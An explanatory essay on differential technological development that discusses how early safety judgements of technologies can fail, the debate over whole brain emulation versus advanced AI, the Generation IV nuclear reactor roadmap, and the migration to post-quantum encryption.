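Nielsen also suspects that these judgements follow whatever people currently fear. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, partly because it could speed up defences against nanotechnology. At the time, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI. By 2024 this had reversed, and Nielsen doubted that many people would still count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders how much of this comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of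 judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind. A kinder explanation is that people had learned more about AI in the meantime. Either way, a label from 2002 would mislead a 2024 reader who didn't know its date.

Nielsen later raised a more basic objection. In *Which Future?* (2026), he argues that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Biologists who design viruses for gene therapy need to control how a virus spreads and evades the immune system, and the same knowledge would help someone design a pathogen. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out of its training data any viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells. But they released the model and its training code openly, so others can restore that knowledge with further training. If Nielsen is right, a mapmaker can't correctly label "understand how viruses spread"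 as safe or dangerous, and can only label the applications that follow from it. He admits that his claim is a rule of thumb, and he thinks that whether deeper understanding does more good than harm overall depends on how the universe happens to work.

Nielsen's own judgement of AI alignment has shifted too. In January 2024 he gave successful alignment work as an example of differential technological development, although he already thought some of it had sped up dangerous AI. Two years later he argued that nearly all alignment work at the leading laboratories also serves their business goals, and that much of it accelerates AI.

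### Judging before the evidence arrives

In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that Ufimtsev heard his work had no significant military or economic value, and that military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing it openly. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

The censors had good reason to look for military uses. But Sandberg chose the story because they failed, and nobody has counted the papers they judged correctly, so we don't know how often they were wrong. Their failure is still worrying because their question was easier than a mapmaker's. They had to decide only whether the research mattered to the military at all, not whether radar-evading aircraft would make the world safer.

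People can also misjudge a device they are building. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen explains that they had wrongly assumed one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would be inert.

Both stories illustrate one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they know too little about its effects to be sure which course to choose. By the time the effects are clear, companies, customers and laws depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. The political consequence, according to Sandberg, is that the people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most.

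A map for differential technological development is a tool for acting early, so its users meet the dilemma at its worst. Suppose a funder can back a project now, with a 60 per cent chance of having judged it correctly, or wait ten years and be 90 per cent sure. Backing it now does 10 units of good if the judgement is right and 10 units of harm if it is wrong. In ten years the technology will have largely settled, and the same money will do only 2 units of good or harm. The expected results are

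now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

later: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.

Acting early is slightly better, even though the funder knows less at that point. But if a wrong judgement does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the result falls to −2 for acting now and only to 1.4 for waiting. When a mistake would be hard to undo, the funder should probably wait, or spend the early money on finding out more.

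### When the judgement is easier

Sandberg replies that judging technologies can be unreliable in general and still be easy in many cases. It is fairly obvious, for example, that solar power is good on the whole and that a new poison that lingers in the environment is bad. He suggests several conditions that make a technology easier to judge.

People can sometimes foresee a technology's risk because it comes from the technology's defining feature. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would be more destructive than a conventional one long before anybody built it. Research that makes a dangerous pathogen more transmissible also carries an obvious risk, because that is the researchers' goal.

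Steady improvement also makes a technology easier to predict, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so consistently that Sandberg expects it to become nearly impossible for people to keep their genomes private. When a technology spreads slowly or in a controlled way, people have time to watch what happens and respond, as they did with car safety.

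These conditions mostly help people recognise dangers. For recognising protections, Sandberg draws on Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who studied when technology can solve social problems. They found that a fix is more likely to work if it acts directly on the problem's cause and people can measure its success by criteria that few dispute. Sandberg is much less confident about general-purpose technologies and protections that work through a long chain of indirect effects.

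A technology can meet Sandberg's conditions for a good fix and still turn out badly. Nielsen describes how manufacturers replaced the poisonous ammonia in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The replacement acted directly on the problem, and households could easily see the benefit, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer. A mapmaker can use the conditions to judge whether a fix will solve the stated problem, but somebody still has to ask what else it will do.

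Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is an easy case, and Sandberg cites it as a clear example of differential technological development. The danger follows from a defining feature of quantum computers, since a large enough one could solve the mathematical problems that today's most widely used public-key encryption relies on. Quantum computers are improving in steps, and few organisations can build them. The new encryption replaces the part that would fail, and cryptographers can test it by trying to break it.

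Even here, the agreement depends on a value judgement, because most people with a say in it want existing secrets to stay secret. Sandberg lists encryption among the technologies whose overall effect people still dispute. A police force that thought criminals already had too much secrecy might consider the quantum computer the protective technology.

### Brain emulation and the 2008 roadmap

Whole brain emulation would be much harder to judge. To emulate a brain, researchers would record how a particular person's brain cells connect and what state they are in, work out the rules the cells follow, and run the result as a program. If it worked, the program would think, remember and make decisions as that person would.

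Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, published in 2008 after a workshop at Oxford, is the best-known roadmap for emulating a brain. It divides the task into scanning a brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model. An emulation needs all three steps, but there is more than one way to do each.

The roadmap also ranked possible emulations by how much detail they would include, from whole regions of the brain down to single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a network of simplified neurons would need about 10^18 operations a second, and that a model that included the cells' metabolism would need about 10^25, ten million times as many. They were mainly concerned with feasibility, which is a separate question from whether emulation should arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. Sandberg's conditions are much less helpful on that second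 question than they are on encryption.

| Condition | Quantum-safe encryption | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk comes from a defining feature | Yes: quantum computers can solve the relevant problems | Partly: one of the main fears concerns unfinished versions |
| Improvement in small steps | Yes | Partly: worms and flies come first, but reveal little about how an emulated person would use power |
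| Slow or controlled spread | Yes, for quantum computers | Unclear: early emulations need huge computers, but a thief could copy the files |
| Fix acts directly on the problem | Yes: it replaces the part that would fail | No: it depends on what emulated people choose to do |
| Agreed test of success | Mostly: experts try to break it | No |

The last row is a problem for scientists as well as funders. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, scientists have no consensus on what would count as a "good enough" emulation.

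### The argument for emulation first

People who want emulation to come before other advanced AI rely on roughly these premises:

1. Sooner or later, people will build AI that is far more capable than they are, and if it lacked human values the result could be disastrous.
2. A faithful emulation of a decent person would keep that person's values, whereas a purpose-built AI would have to acquire good values in some other way.
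3. Emulated people could run at high speed or in many copies, so they could do far more research and supervision than biological people.
4. With their help, humanity would be more likely to build other advanced AI safely.
5. Emulation can arrive first.

In 2017 Daniel Eth compared three pathways to human-level AI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain (often called neuromorphic AI), and emulating a particular brain. He took up Bostrom's argument that the neuromorphic pathway is the least safe, because neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to align, and would also lack the compassion that a whole human brain contains. Eth argued that achieving emulation first would be better than achieving AI from scratch first, because emulated people could manage the later move to AI built from scratch. He recommended work on nanoscale probes, which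 would record brain activity in very fine detail, because he thought emulation needed that detail more than neuromorphic AI did.

The second premise requires more than a good scan. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, separates the rules by which neurons respond from moment to moment from the rules by which they change over hours and days. The moment-to-moment rules seem fairly robust, since patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slower rules seem delicate, because antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might start out as the right person and then drift, as though it had been taking a drug for months. According to the memo, the result could be someone "effectively drunk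 or insane".

It is also unclear whether people could trust even a perfect copy. The memo's author points out that developers can already see far more of what happens inside a language model than anyone can see inside a person. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI because people have so much experience of human minds. These claims are compatible, since the first is about access to internal workings and the second is about familiarity with behaviour. That familiarity would help less if the emulation ran in circumstances no human had ever faced.

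The fourth premise is that emulated people would use their advantages well. They would not age or die, so they could keep a set of values in power for a very long time. 80,000 Hours, which counts stable totalitarianism among the worst outcomes, isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good overall. Nielsen finds brain-computer interfaces and "uploads", another name for emulations, interesting because they would change the conditions of the alignment problem, but he can't tell whether they would make the underlying problem better or worse.

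### The argument that partial progress would help AI first

The opposing argument accepts that a complete and faithful emulation could be very valuable. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to what researchers would produce along the way:

1. Researchers will learn to emulate the brain piece by piece, because some parts are much easier to record and model than others.
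2. Long before they can emulate a whole person, they will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains so capable, such as the way they learn.
3. AI developers can use those pieces without the rest. They can fill the gaps with machine learning, since they don't need the result to be human.
4. This would bring forward powerful AI that lacks human values.
5. An emulation project is much more likely to stall partway than to finish.

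The essay concludes that solving nearly all the problems would be great, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad. In Eth's terms, researchers who solved only some of the problems would start on the safest pathway and end up helping people on the least safe one.

At least one supporter of emulation has described this transfer as a benefit. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents accurate brain models as a way to study nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". The purpose is ordinary scientific discovery, but someone who accepted the third premise would see the transfer as the main danger.

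A small calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides part. Suppose a complete emulation would be worth 100 units and a partial one would do 20 units of harm. A project has a 10 per cent chance of finishing, a 60 per cent chance of stalling with useful partial results, and a 30 per cent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is

0.1 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = −2.

If partial results did only half as much harm, the expected value would be +4. Two funders who agreed on every other number could therefore still disagree about whether to support the project.

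Readers of the essay disputed different premises. One defended connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He accepted that a project aiming at complete brain emulation would probably be harmful, but he thought a wiring map on its own would give AI developers little. The map captures the brain at one moment, so it shows what an animal has learned better than how it learns. Thousands of studies have already examined the cortex, where he thinks most learning happens.

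He expects wiring maps to be much more useful for studying innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. These depend on a few thousand groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain, and he estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could help researchers choose which ones to study first, and what they learned might help them give an AI good motives. The essay's author answered that published wiring maps would probably still make partial emulation easier, and doubted that they would help much with alignment.

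Their exchange moves the dispute from emulation as a whole to two of its prerequisites, the brain's wiring and its rules for learning. A faithful emulation needs both, but AI developers would mainly want the learning rules, so those are the more worrying shared prerequisite. This also complicates Eth's advice, because probes that record the brain in fine detail would help emulation but could help neuromorphic AI too if they revealed how neurons learn.

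Another reader thought that leaks hardly mattered, because AI companies were improving their systems quickly without brain research. The essay's author replied that emulation is worth pursuing only if a human brain can do something important that AI can't. In that case, researchers will have put that ability into a computer before the emulation is complete, and somebody could copy it.

The reply is strong, but it can be answered. An emulation could be valuable because people trusted its values, even if an AI had all its other abilities. Developers would gain little capability from copying what made it valuable. The case for developing emulation first would then rest almost entirely on the second premise, that a person's values can be copied faithfully, and emulations would need to be cheap enough to use.

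### What the field's slow progress does to both arguments

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 if the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. Saad (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, says that progress toward detailed emulation of the human brain is modest compared with progress in AI, and that such emulation may not be feasible for decades.

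Researchers have known the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly forty years, but they still can't emulate the animal faithfully. According to the 2026 memo, the most advanced simulation of it reproduces basic movement but cannot learn. Researchers completed the wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but no one has yet completed one for a mouse. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections. By the memo's estimate, scanning one would cost roughly $100 billion with current electron microscopes, or perhaps $4 billion with a faster optical method that nobody has yet assembled.

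The memo quotes an optimistic forecast from Max Schons, who co-led the 2025 report. He guesses that, if emulation succeeds with much smaller brains, a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

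The memo's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. On that view, the fifth premise of the argument for developing emulation first is false unless people deliberately hold AI back. Advanced AI could speed up the remaining work, but researchers would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice, and fix, slice and scan a human brain. The author estimates that this would take about six months if everything goes well, but thinks more than a year is more realistic.

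Early emulations would also be expensive. The memo estimates that one would occupy about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost around $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed. At that speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost about $8,000, or 40 times what the memo assumes for a senior professional. That weakens the third premise, because nobody could afford to run many copies.

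Slow progress in emulation research weakens the opposing argument too. If human-level AI arrives within ten years, partial emulations may come too late to contribute much. Both arguments become stronger if governments agree to halt AI development for a long time. Researchers would then have time to finish an emulation, but their partial results could also give someone a new way to build the AI that the agreement was meant to prevent. The LessWrong essay makes this point and describes emulation research during a halt as a kind of covert AI research. Governments would therefore have to include some neuroscience in the agreement or accept the risk.

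The memo also tries to calculate what $100 million of research before human-level AI would achieve. It estimates that the money would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. This matters only if a halt in AI development would otherwise collapse just before emulation was ready. If the halt has a constant rate *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months, and the research saves Δ months, the chance that the saving makes the difference is about

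*h* × Δ × e^(−*hT*).

This is largest when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, it comes to 0.9 per cent. The memo uses 0.3 per cent as a more realistic figure. It then allows a 1 per cent chance that such a halt occurs and that emulations are useful, and assumes that having them in time would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. The overall benefit is

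0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three in a million.

But by the memo's estimate, the same $100 million would also bring human-level AI forward by about a day. Whether the investment does good or harm then depends on how much a day's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe. If delaying AI by a year would lower that risk by one percentage point, a day's delay would lower it by about 27 in a million, nine times the benefit from emulation. The investment's benefit and harm would balance if a year's delay lowered the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster progress is right, delay might have no benefit or even do harm.

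None of these numbers is reliable. The memo's author used the AI system Claude extensively for the estimates and calls the framework deliberately stylised. But the calculation shows that even a tiny effect on AI can outweigh the benefit, because the benefit is also tiny.

### Putting the disagreement on the map

The people who study emulation know about the dispute. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a talk by Robert Long on emulation and AI strategy, alongside talks on modelling the brain's structure and on whether emulation could compete economically. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues is mainly technical and leaves out ethical and social questions, including whether an emulation would preserve a person's personality. That was a reasonable limit for a technical survey, but a funder who used it as a roadmap would find nothing on the premise that matters most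 to the safety argument.

A mapmaker can attach the dispute to the nodes it concerns. The entries below are an illustration, as they might stand in October 2026.

| Node | Why it might reduce risk | Why it might increase risk | What the disagreement turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring map of a mouse brain | Could help explain innate drives | Could help someone imitate the cortex | Whether the map reveals anything new about learning |
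| Rules by which neurons learn | A faithful emulation needs them | AI developers could use them alone | Whether they would still improve the best AI |
| Complete human emulation | Capable minds with human values | Lasting concentration of power | Whether a copy would stay faithful and trustworthy |

A single colour for "safe" or "dangerous" would hide all of this. An average would be just as unhelpful, because a node that half the experts rated strongly protective and half rated strongly dangerous would look harmless. The entry should also record who made each judgement. Nielsen wants independent evaluations from people with different backgrounds and suggests that prediction markets might help. He also wants reviewers to repeat the evaluation regularly, so every entry needs a date and a list of events that would prompt a new review. For the emulation nodes, these could include an international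 halt to AI development, a mouse emulation that can learn, or a much cheaper way to scan.

Naming the assumption is most useful when somebody can test it. Researchers have published a detailed map of part of a mouse's cortex, the MICrONS dataset, so a reviewer can check whether AI developers have used it to improve their systems. If several have, the warning on the wiring map should be stronger. If none has after some years, the case for funding a complete map improves, though the rules for learning would still need to be judged separately. A funder who doesn't want to wait can look for work that is worthwhile either way. For example, 80,000 Hours is unsure whether anyone should speed up emulation, but is reasonably confident that research on how to govern it could be important.

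## What happened when safety was made a goal of the roadmap?

Two large government roadmaps have had safety among their goals for long enough to compare the plans with what followed. The first, published in 2002, chose six types of nuclear reactor to develop. By 2026 none had reached the market in the form its planners described. The second is a set of plans for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. The replacement may finish too late to protect some secrets, but the plans have already changed the web browsers most people use.

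### Scoring the reactor designs

Nine governments met in Washington in January 2000 to plan a new generation of nuclear reactors. They formed the Generation IV International Forum, which Switzerland joined in 2002. The forum set out its plan in *A Technology Roadmap for Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* (2002), written with NERAC, a committee that advised the US Department of Energy. The roadmap classes the prototypes of the 1950s and 1960s as the first generation, the large commercial plants that followed as the second, and the improved designs of the 1990s as the third. The governments wanted a fourth generation ready for wide use by 2030.

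The roadmap set eight goals for the reactors and declared them all equally important. Three were about safety and reliability. The reactors should run safely and reliably, be very unlikely to suffer core damage, and never require an emergency response outside the plant. Another goal was to make the reactors a very unattractive source of material for weapons and protect them better against terrorists. Two sustainability goals were to use fuel efficiently and produce less long-lived waste. The last two were low costs and a financial risk no worse than that of other energy projects.

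Specialists turned the goals into 15 criteria and 24 measurements. To judge the risk of core damage, for example, they asked how reliably a design could control the chain reaction and remove the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown. To judge the weapons risk, they looked at whether the fuel cycle separated out material that could go into a bomb. They picked criteria that would help tell the designs apart and did not try to cover every risk.

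The scoring rules are in NERAC and the Generation IV International Forum's *Final System Screening Evaluation Methodology R&D Report* (2002). Assessors compared each design with an advanced third-generation water-cooled reactor, on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". Since many of the designs existed only on paper, the assessors gave each one a range of possible scores, with a probability for each score. The top of the range showed how the design would perform if all the research succeeded, and the bottom if the designers' assumptions proved wrong. A design's "potential" was an optimistic value from this range, typically the 75th percentile.

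This choice favours untried designs. Suppose a familiar design is certain to score +1, while an untried one has a 60 per cent chance of scoring −1 and a 40 per cent chance of scoring +2. The familiar design has the higher average score, 1 against 0.2, but the untried design has more "potential" because its 75th percentile is +2. Comparing designs this way is reasonable for choosing research projects, because researchers can drop a design that disappoints, but it would be a poor way to decide which reactor is safe enough to build. The rules did require assessors to consider the whole range of scores, along with the cost of the research, before the final selection.

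Researchers submitted more than 100 ideas, about a third of them from outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Generation IV Roadmap Overview* (2002). The working groups merged similar ideas and dropped a few, leaving 30 concepts in September 2001 and 19 in March 2002. Ten of the 19 became the final six after the Forum combined two sodium-cooled concepts into one, three lead-cooled concepts into another, and two that used very hot, high-pressure water into a third. Most of the other nine closely resembled designs on a separate list of 16 that companies could probably build by 2015.

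The table shows how the Forum rated the six, the earliest year it thought each could be ready, and its estimate of the research cost before any demonstration plant.

| System | Sustainability | Economics | Safety | Weapons resistance | Earliest year | Research cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium-cooled fast reactor | top | good | good | good | 2015 | $610 million |
| Very-high-temperature reactor | neutral | high | high | good | 2020 | $670 million |
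| Gas-cooled fast reactor | top | good | good | good | 2025 | $940 million |
| Lead-cooled fast reactor | top | good | good | top | 2025 | $990 million |
| Molten salt reactor | top | neutral | good | good | 2025 | $1,000 million |
| Supercritical-water-cooled reactor | high in one version | high | good | good | 2025 | $870 million |

The sodium-cooled reactor looks cheap partly because the Forum budgeted for its fuel recycling separately.

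### What the safety scores decided

Five of the six systems have the same safety rating, so safety can't have affected their ranking much. It also had little effect on which designs were selected. The Department of Energy's overview named only one group, the gas-cooled reactors that use slow neutrons, as especially strong on safety and reliability. Four of the 19 concepts belonged to this group, but only the very-high-temperature reactor made the final six. Two of the others had versions on the list for 2015.

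The governments' representatives talked until they agreed on six systems. Under the rules, the selection was "not a simple mechanical task", and the scores were never meant to settle it automatically. The representatives wanted systems that made significant progress toward the goals and that together could generate electricity, produce hydrogen and consume long-lived waste. They also wanted some overlap in case a system failed, and to accommodate the national priorities of the ten countries, each of which would pay only for the systems it chose.

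Some of the scores were also weak evidence. The Forum said no standard method yet existed for judging resistance to weapons proliferation, and recommended research to develop one. It admitted its cost estimates relied partly on analyses from a design's own advocates, which it could not check.

The Forum gave all eight goals equal importance, which left it with a conflict between two of them. Four systems ranked highest for sustainability because they would recycle their fuel, which stretches the supply of uranium and reduces long-lived waste. But recycling can involve separating plutonium, which people can use in bombs. The Forum therefore required that recycling never separate plutonium from the other heavy elements in used fuel. Advocates of differential technological development ask for this kind of mitigation, written into the design at the start. The requirement also made the plan depend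 on recycling methods that nobody had yet proved on a commercial scale.

Safety worked mainly as an entry requirement. A design needed a credible claim to be at least as safe as the best existing reactors, but its future then depended on other considerations.

### The reactor dates and what people built

The Forum divided the work on each system into three phases. In the viability phase, researchers would find out whether the basic ideas worked. In the performance phase, they would develop the main parts at engineering scale. The demonstration phase meant building and running a plant, which would take at least six years and cost several billion dollars. For the molten salt reactor, researchers were supposed to select the core materials by 2006 and the fuel salt by 2007, then settle how to remove waste products from the liquid fuel by 2012. For the gas-cooled fast reactor, they would test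 fuel samples in existing reactors until 2011 and larger prototypes until 2019.

By May 2014 the Forum had published an update, and the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International compared the new dates with the original ones. The end of the viability phase had slipped by an average of 4.7 years, and the end of the performance phase by 7.2 years. The last column of this table shows what existed by 2026.

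| System | End of performance phase, 2002 plan | Same, 2014 update | Built by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium-cooled | 2015 | 2022 | Large reactors in Russia, from an older programme |
| Very-high-temperature | 2015 | 2025 | A cooler relative in China |
| Gas-cooled fast | 2020 | 2030 | None |
| Lead-cooled | 2020 | 2021 | A Russian demonstration plant, begun in 2021 |
| Molten salt | 2020 | 2030 | A small experimental reactor in China |
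| Supercritical water | 2020 | 2025 | None |

The original dates were inconsistent. If the performance phase ended in 2020 and a demonstration took at least six years, a system could not be ready before 2026, yet the Forum gave 2025 for four systems. For the gas-cooled fast reactor, 2025 was the year a prototype might start running. The sodium-cooled reactor was supposed to be ready in 2015, the same year its performance phase ended. The Forum based that date on existing experience with the fuel, but it also said that any Generation IV system would need a demonstration.

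That experience explains more of what followed than the safety scores do. Russia's BN-800, a sodium-cooled fast reactor, entered commercial service in 2016, a year after the roadmap's date. But engineers had started building it in the 1980s, and its predecessor had been producing electricity since 1980. The BN-800 confirmed that a large sodium-cooled reactor can run, which people already knew, and it lacked the complete recycling system that the Forum had planned.

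China's HTR-PM, which entered commercial service in December 2023, is the best evidence in favor of the safety scores. It belongs to the gas-cooled family that the assessors rated most highly. Its fuel consists of small coated particles inside graphite balls, and the core produces so little heat for its size that it should cool down without pumps or operators. In 2023 engineers tested this by cutting off the active cooling while the reactors were producing power, and the cores cooled by themselves. However, the gas leaves the reactor at about 750°C, well below the 2002 roadmap's target of more than 1,000°C for making hydrogen. China had also built a smaller test reactor of the same type first, and its government was willing to pay for the larger one. Designs with similar safety features did not get that support elsewhere, and South Africa's government stopped funding its version, the Pebble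 Bed Modular Reactor, in 2010.

Technical maturity wasn't enough to get a reactor built either. In 2015, France's radiation safety institute examined the six systems and found only the sodium-cooled reactor mature enough for a prototype before 2050, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet. Four years later, France shelved its own sodium-cooled prototype, ASTRID. Uranium was cheap, so there was little commercial reason to build a reactor that used less of it.

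A panel of industry advisers had warned about this. The Generation IV International Forum's *2013 GIF Annual Report* (2013) records their view that an innovation needs a legitimate use in the market as well as technical success. They said that the market did not support recycling fuel and that governments would have to create the incentives. They saw no special safety advantage in a reactor being fourth-generation, because regulators would expect any new reactor to give people outside the plant the same protection.

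The Forum could not create those incentives. It had no permanent staff and no central fund for projects, and its 2013 report describes the dates as indicative because they depended on each country's funding and licensing. The same report attributes slow cooperation partly to the global economic downturn and to policy changes after a major nuclear accident. Utilities that wanted a new reactor mostly bought water-cooled designs. Several of these designs, including the AP1000 and the European Pressurised Reactor, were on the Forum's list for 2015.

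### What a quantum computer could do to encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key and use it to scramble everything they send. They have no shared key beforehand, so they use public-key encryption to agree on one even if someone is listening. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. The common RSA-2048 system uses 617-digit numbers, and no known method would let an ordinary computer factor one in a useful time.

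In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a quantum computer quickly factor the large numbers used in RSA encryption. The method would also break elliptic-curve encryption, the other widely used kind of public-key encryption. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to run it on a real key.

A spy can record an encrypted connection today, including the exchange in which the two computers agreed on their key. Once he has a quantum computer, he can work out the key from the recording and read everything. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Better encryption introduced after the recording doesn't protect it.

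Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender. A future quantum computer could forge them, but a spy gains nothing by recording signatures today, so replacing them is less urgent in most cases. The exceptions are devices such as satellites and industrial controllers, which may still be checking the same kind of signature 20 years after they leave the factory.

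### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the deadline into a simple formula. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years that it will take to switch to safe encryption, and *z* the number of years until somebody has a capable quantum computer. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch will take 7 years and the machine will arrive in 12. Then *x* + *y* is 17, which is 5 more than 12. A record sent today is safe, because it only has to stay secret until year 10. A record sent in year 7, just before the hospital finishes the switch, has to stay secret until year 17, but a spy who copied it can read it from year 12. The records at risk are those sent between year 2 and year 7, which is five years of traffic.

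A planner who compared only the two arrival dates would miss this, because the new encryption is in place five years before the machine exists and there is no gap between them. But encrypted data can be recorded now and decrypted later, so the hospital has to finish switching as many years before the machine arrives as its records must stay secret. To protect all its new records, it would need to finish in year 2.

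The deadline is different for every kind of data, even when the migration time and the machine's arrival stay the same.

| Years the data must stay secret | *x* + *y* | Shortfall against 12 years | Last safe time to use the old encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | none | year 10 |
| 10 | 17 | 5 years | year 2 |
| 25 | 32 | 20 years | 13 years ago |

Even an instant switch would come too late to protect all the data in the last row. Anything the organisation sent over the past 13 years will still be sensitive when the machine arrives, and the organisation can't protect it if someone has already made a copy.

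The owner of the data usually knows *x*. Past migrations suggest that people underestimate *y*. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures, was weaker than it should be. In 2017, major browsers stopped trusting web certificates that used it, and the US government does not plan to retire it completely until the end of 2030.

The hardest number to estimate is *z*. In a 2024 survey of 32 experts for the Global Risk Institute, the average estimate of the chance of a capable machine within ten years was 19 to 34 per cent, depending on how the analysts read the answers. Researchers have sharply lowered their estimates of how large the machine must be. In 2019 they thought it would need about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to break RSA-2048. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google lowered that estimate to under a million. In March 2026 a group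 led by Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 would be enough to break the elliptic-curve encryption that protects many cryptocurrencies. Those machines would still be far larger than any that exist. If such results led the hospital to cut its estimate of *z* from 12 years to 9, its shortfall would rise from 5 years to 8.

### Standards and deadlines

In 2016, without waiting for a firm date when quantum computers could break current encryption, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers around the world to submit methods based on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. It accepted 69 entries in the first round and let anyone try to break them. In August 2024 it published the first three resulting standards. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC,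 which relies on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

In this contest, as in the reactor selection, experts narrowed a large field to a few candidates. But in cryptography, researchers could expose a bad candidate quickly and with little computing power. In 2022 one researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in about two days on a laptop. A few months later two others broke SIKE, a candidate for key agreement that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. Finding a comparable flaw in a reactor fuel could take years of irradiation.

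Official plans now set dates for giving up the old methods. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging the most common versions of RSA and the weaker elliptic curves after 2030, and forbidding all the vulnerable public-key methods in federal standards after 2035. The US National Security Agency wants new equipment for its most sensitive networks to support the new methods from January 2027.

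The European Union's member states agreed on a coordinated roadmap in June 2025. Every country should have a national plan and have started its first steps by the end of 2026. They should finish moving high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and medium-risk uses and as many of the rest as feasible by the end of 2035.

If an organisation finishes migrating at the end of 2030, Mosca's inequality implies that data it sends up to then, and that must stay secret for ten years, is safe only if nobody has a quantum computer that can break the old encryption before the end of 2040. If it finishes at the end of 2035, that date becomes the end of 2045. The official deadlines therefore protect ten-year secrets only if such a machine is at least 14 years away. The new estimates have made some companies less willing to accept that risk. In March 2026 Google set a 2029 deadline for its own migration, six years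 ahead of the final American and European dates.

### How far the migration has gone

The best public measurements come from the web. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic it received from human users was protected against later decryption. At the start of 2024, the share was a few per cent.

Use of the new key agreement rose so fast because a few companies could make the change for all their users. Google turned it on by default in Chrome in 2024, and Apple did the same in its operating systems in 2025, and most users never noticed. The browsers combined the new method, ML-KEM, with the old one, so a spy has to break both. If ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw, the connection is still as safe as it was before.

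The figure overstates how much data is safe. It covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare, but the data often travels on to the website's own server, where support was much less common. It also leaves out most equipment inside banks, hospitals and factories. Many of those organisations don't have a complete list of where they use encryption, and making one is the first task in most migration plans.

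The switch to post-quantum signatures has hardly begun. In late 2025 the certificates that prove a public website is genuine still used the old methods, partly because post-quantum signatures are much larger. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum method, takes up 2,420, and opening a single web page can involve several signatures. Engineers are looking for ways to send fewer of them.

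### Why encryption was easier to plan

The Forum was choosing among designs that would all produce energy, and hoped the ones it chose would be safer than what utilities could already buy, while the cryptographers were trying to put a defence in place before a danger they could describe precisely arrived. The new encryption only had to do the same work as the old and survive one known kind of attack, so the cryptographers did not have to persuade anyone that it was better in general.

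They could also develop and test the defence before the danger existed. The new methods run on ordinary computers, and mathematicians can study how a quantum computer could attack them without having one. In a technology tree, the defence doesn't depend on the dangerous technology, so it can come first. This is the most valuable feature because money can't replace it. The tests are limited, though, because nobody has proved that the problems behind the new methods are hard for quantum computers, only that skilled people have tried to solve them and failed.

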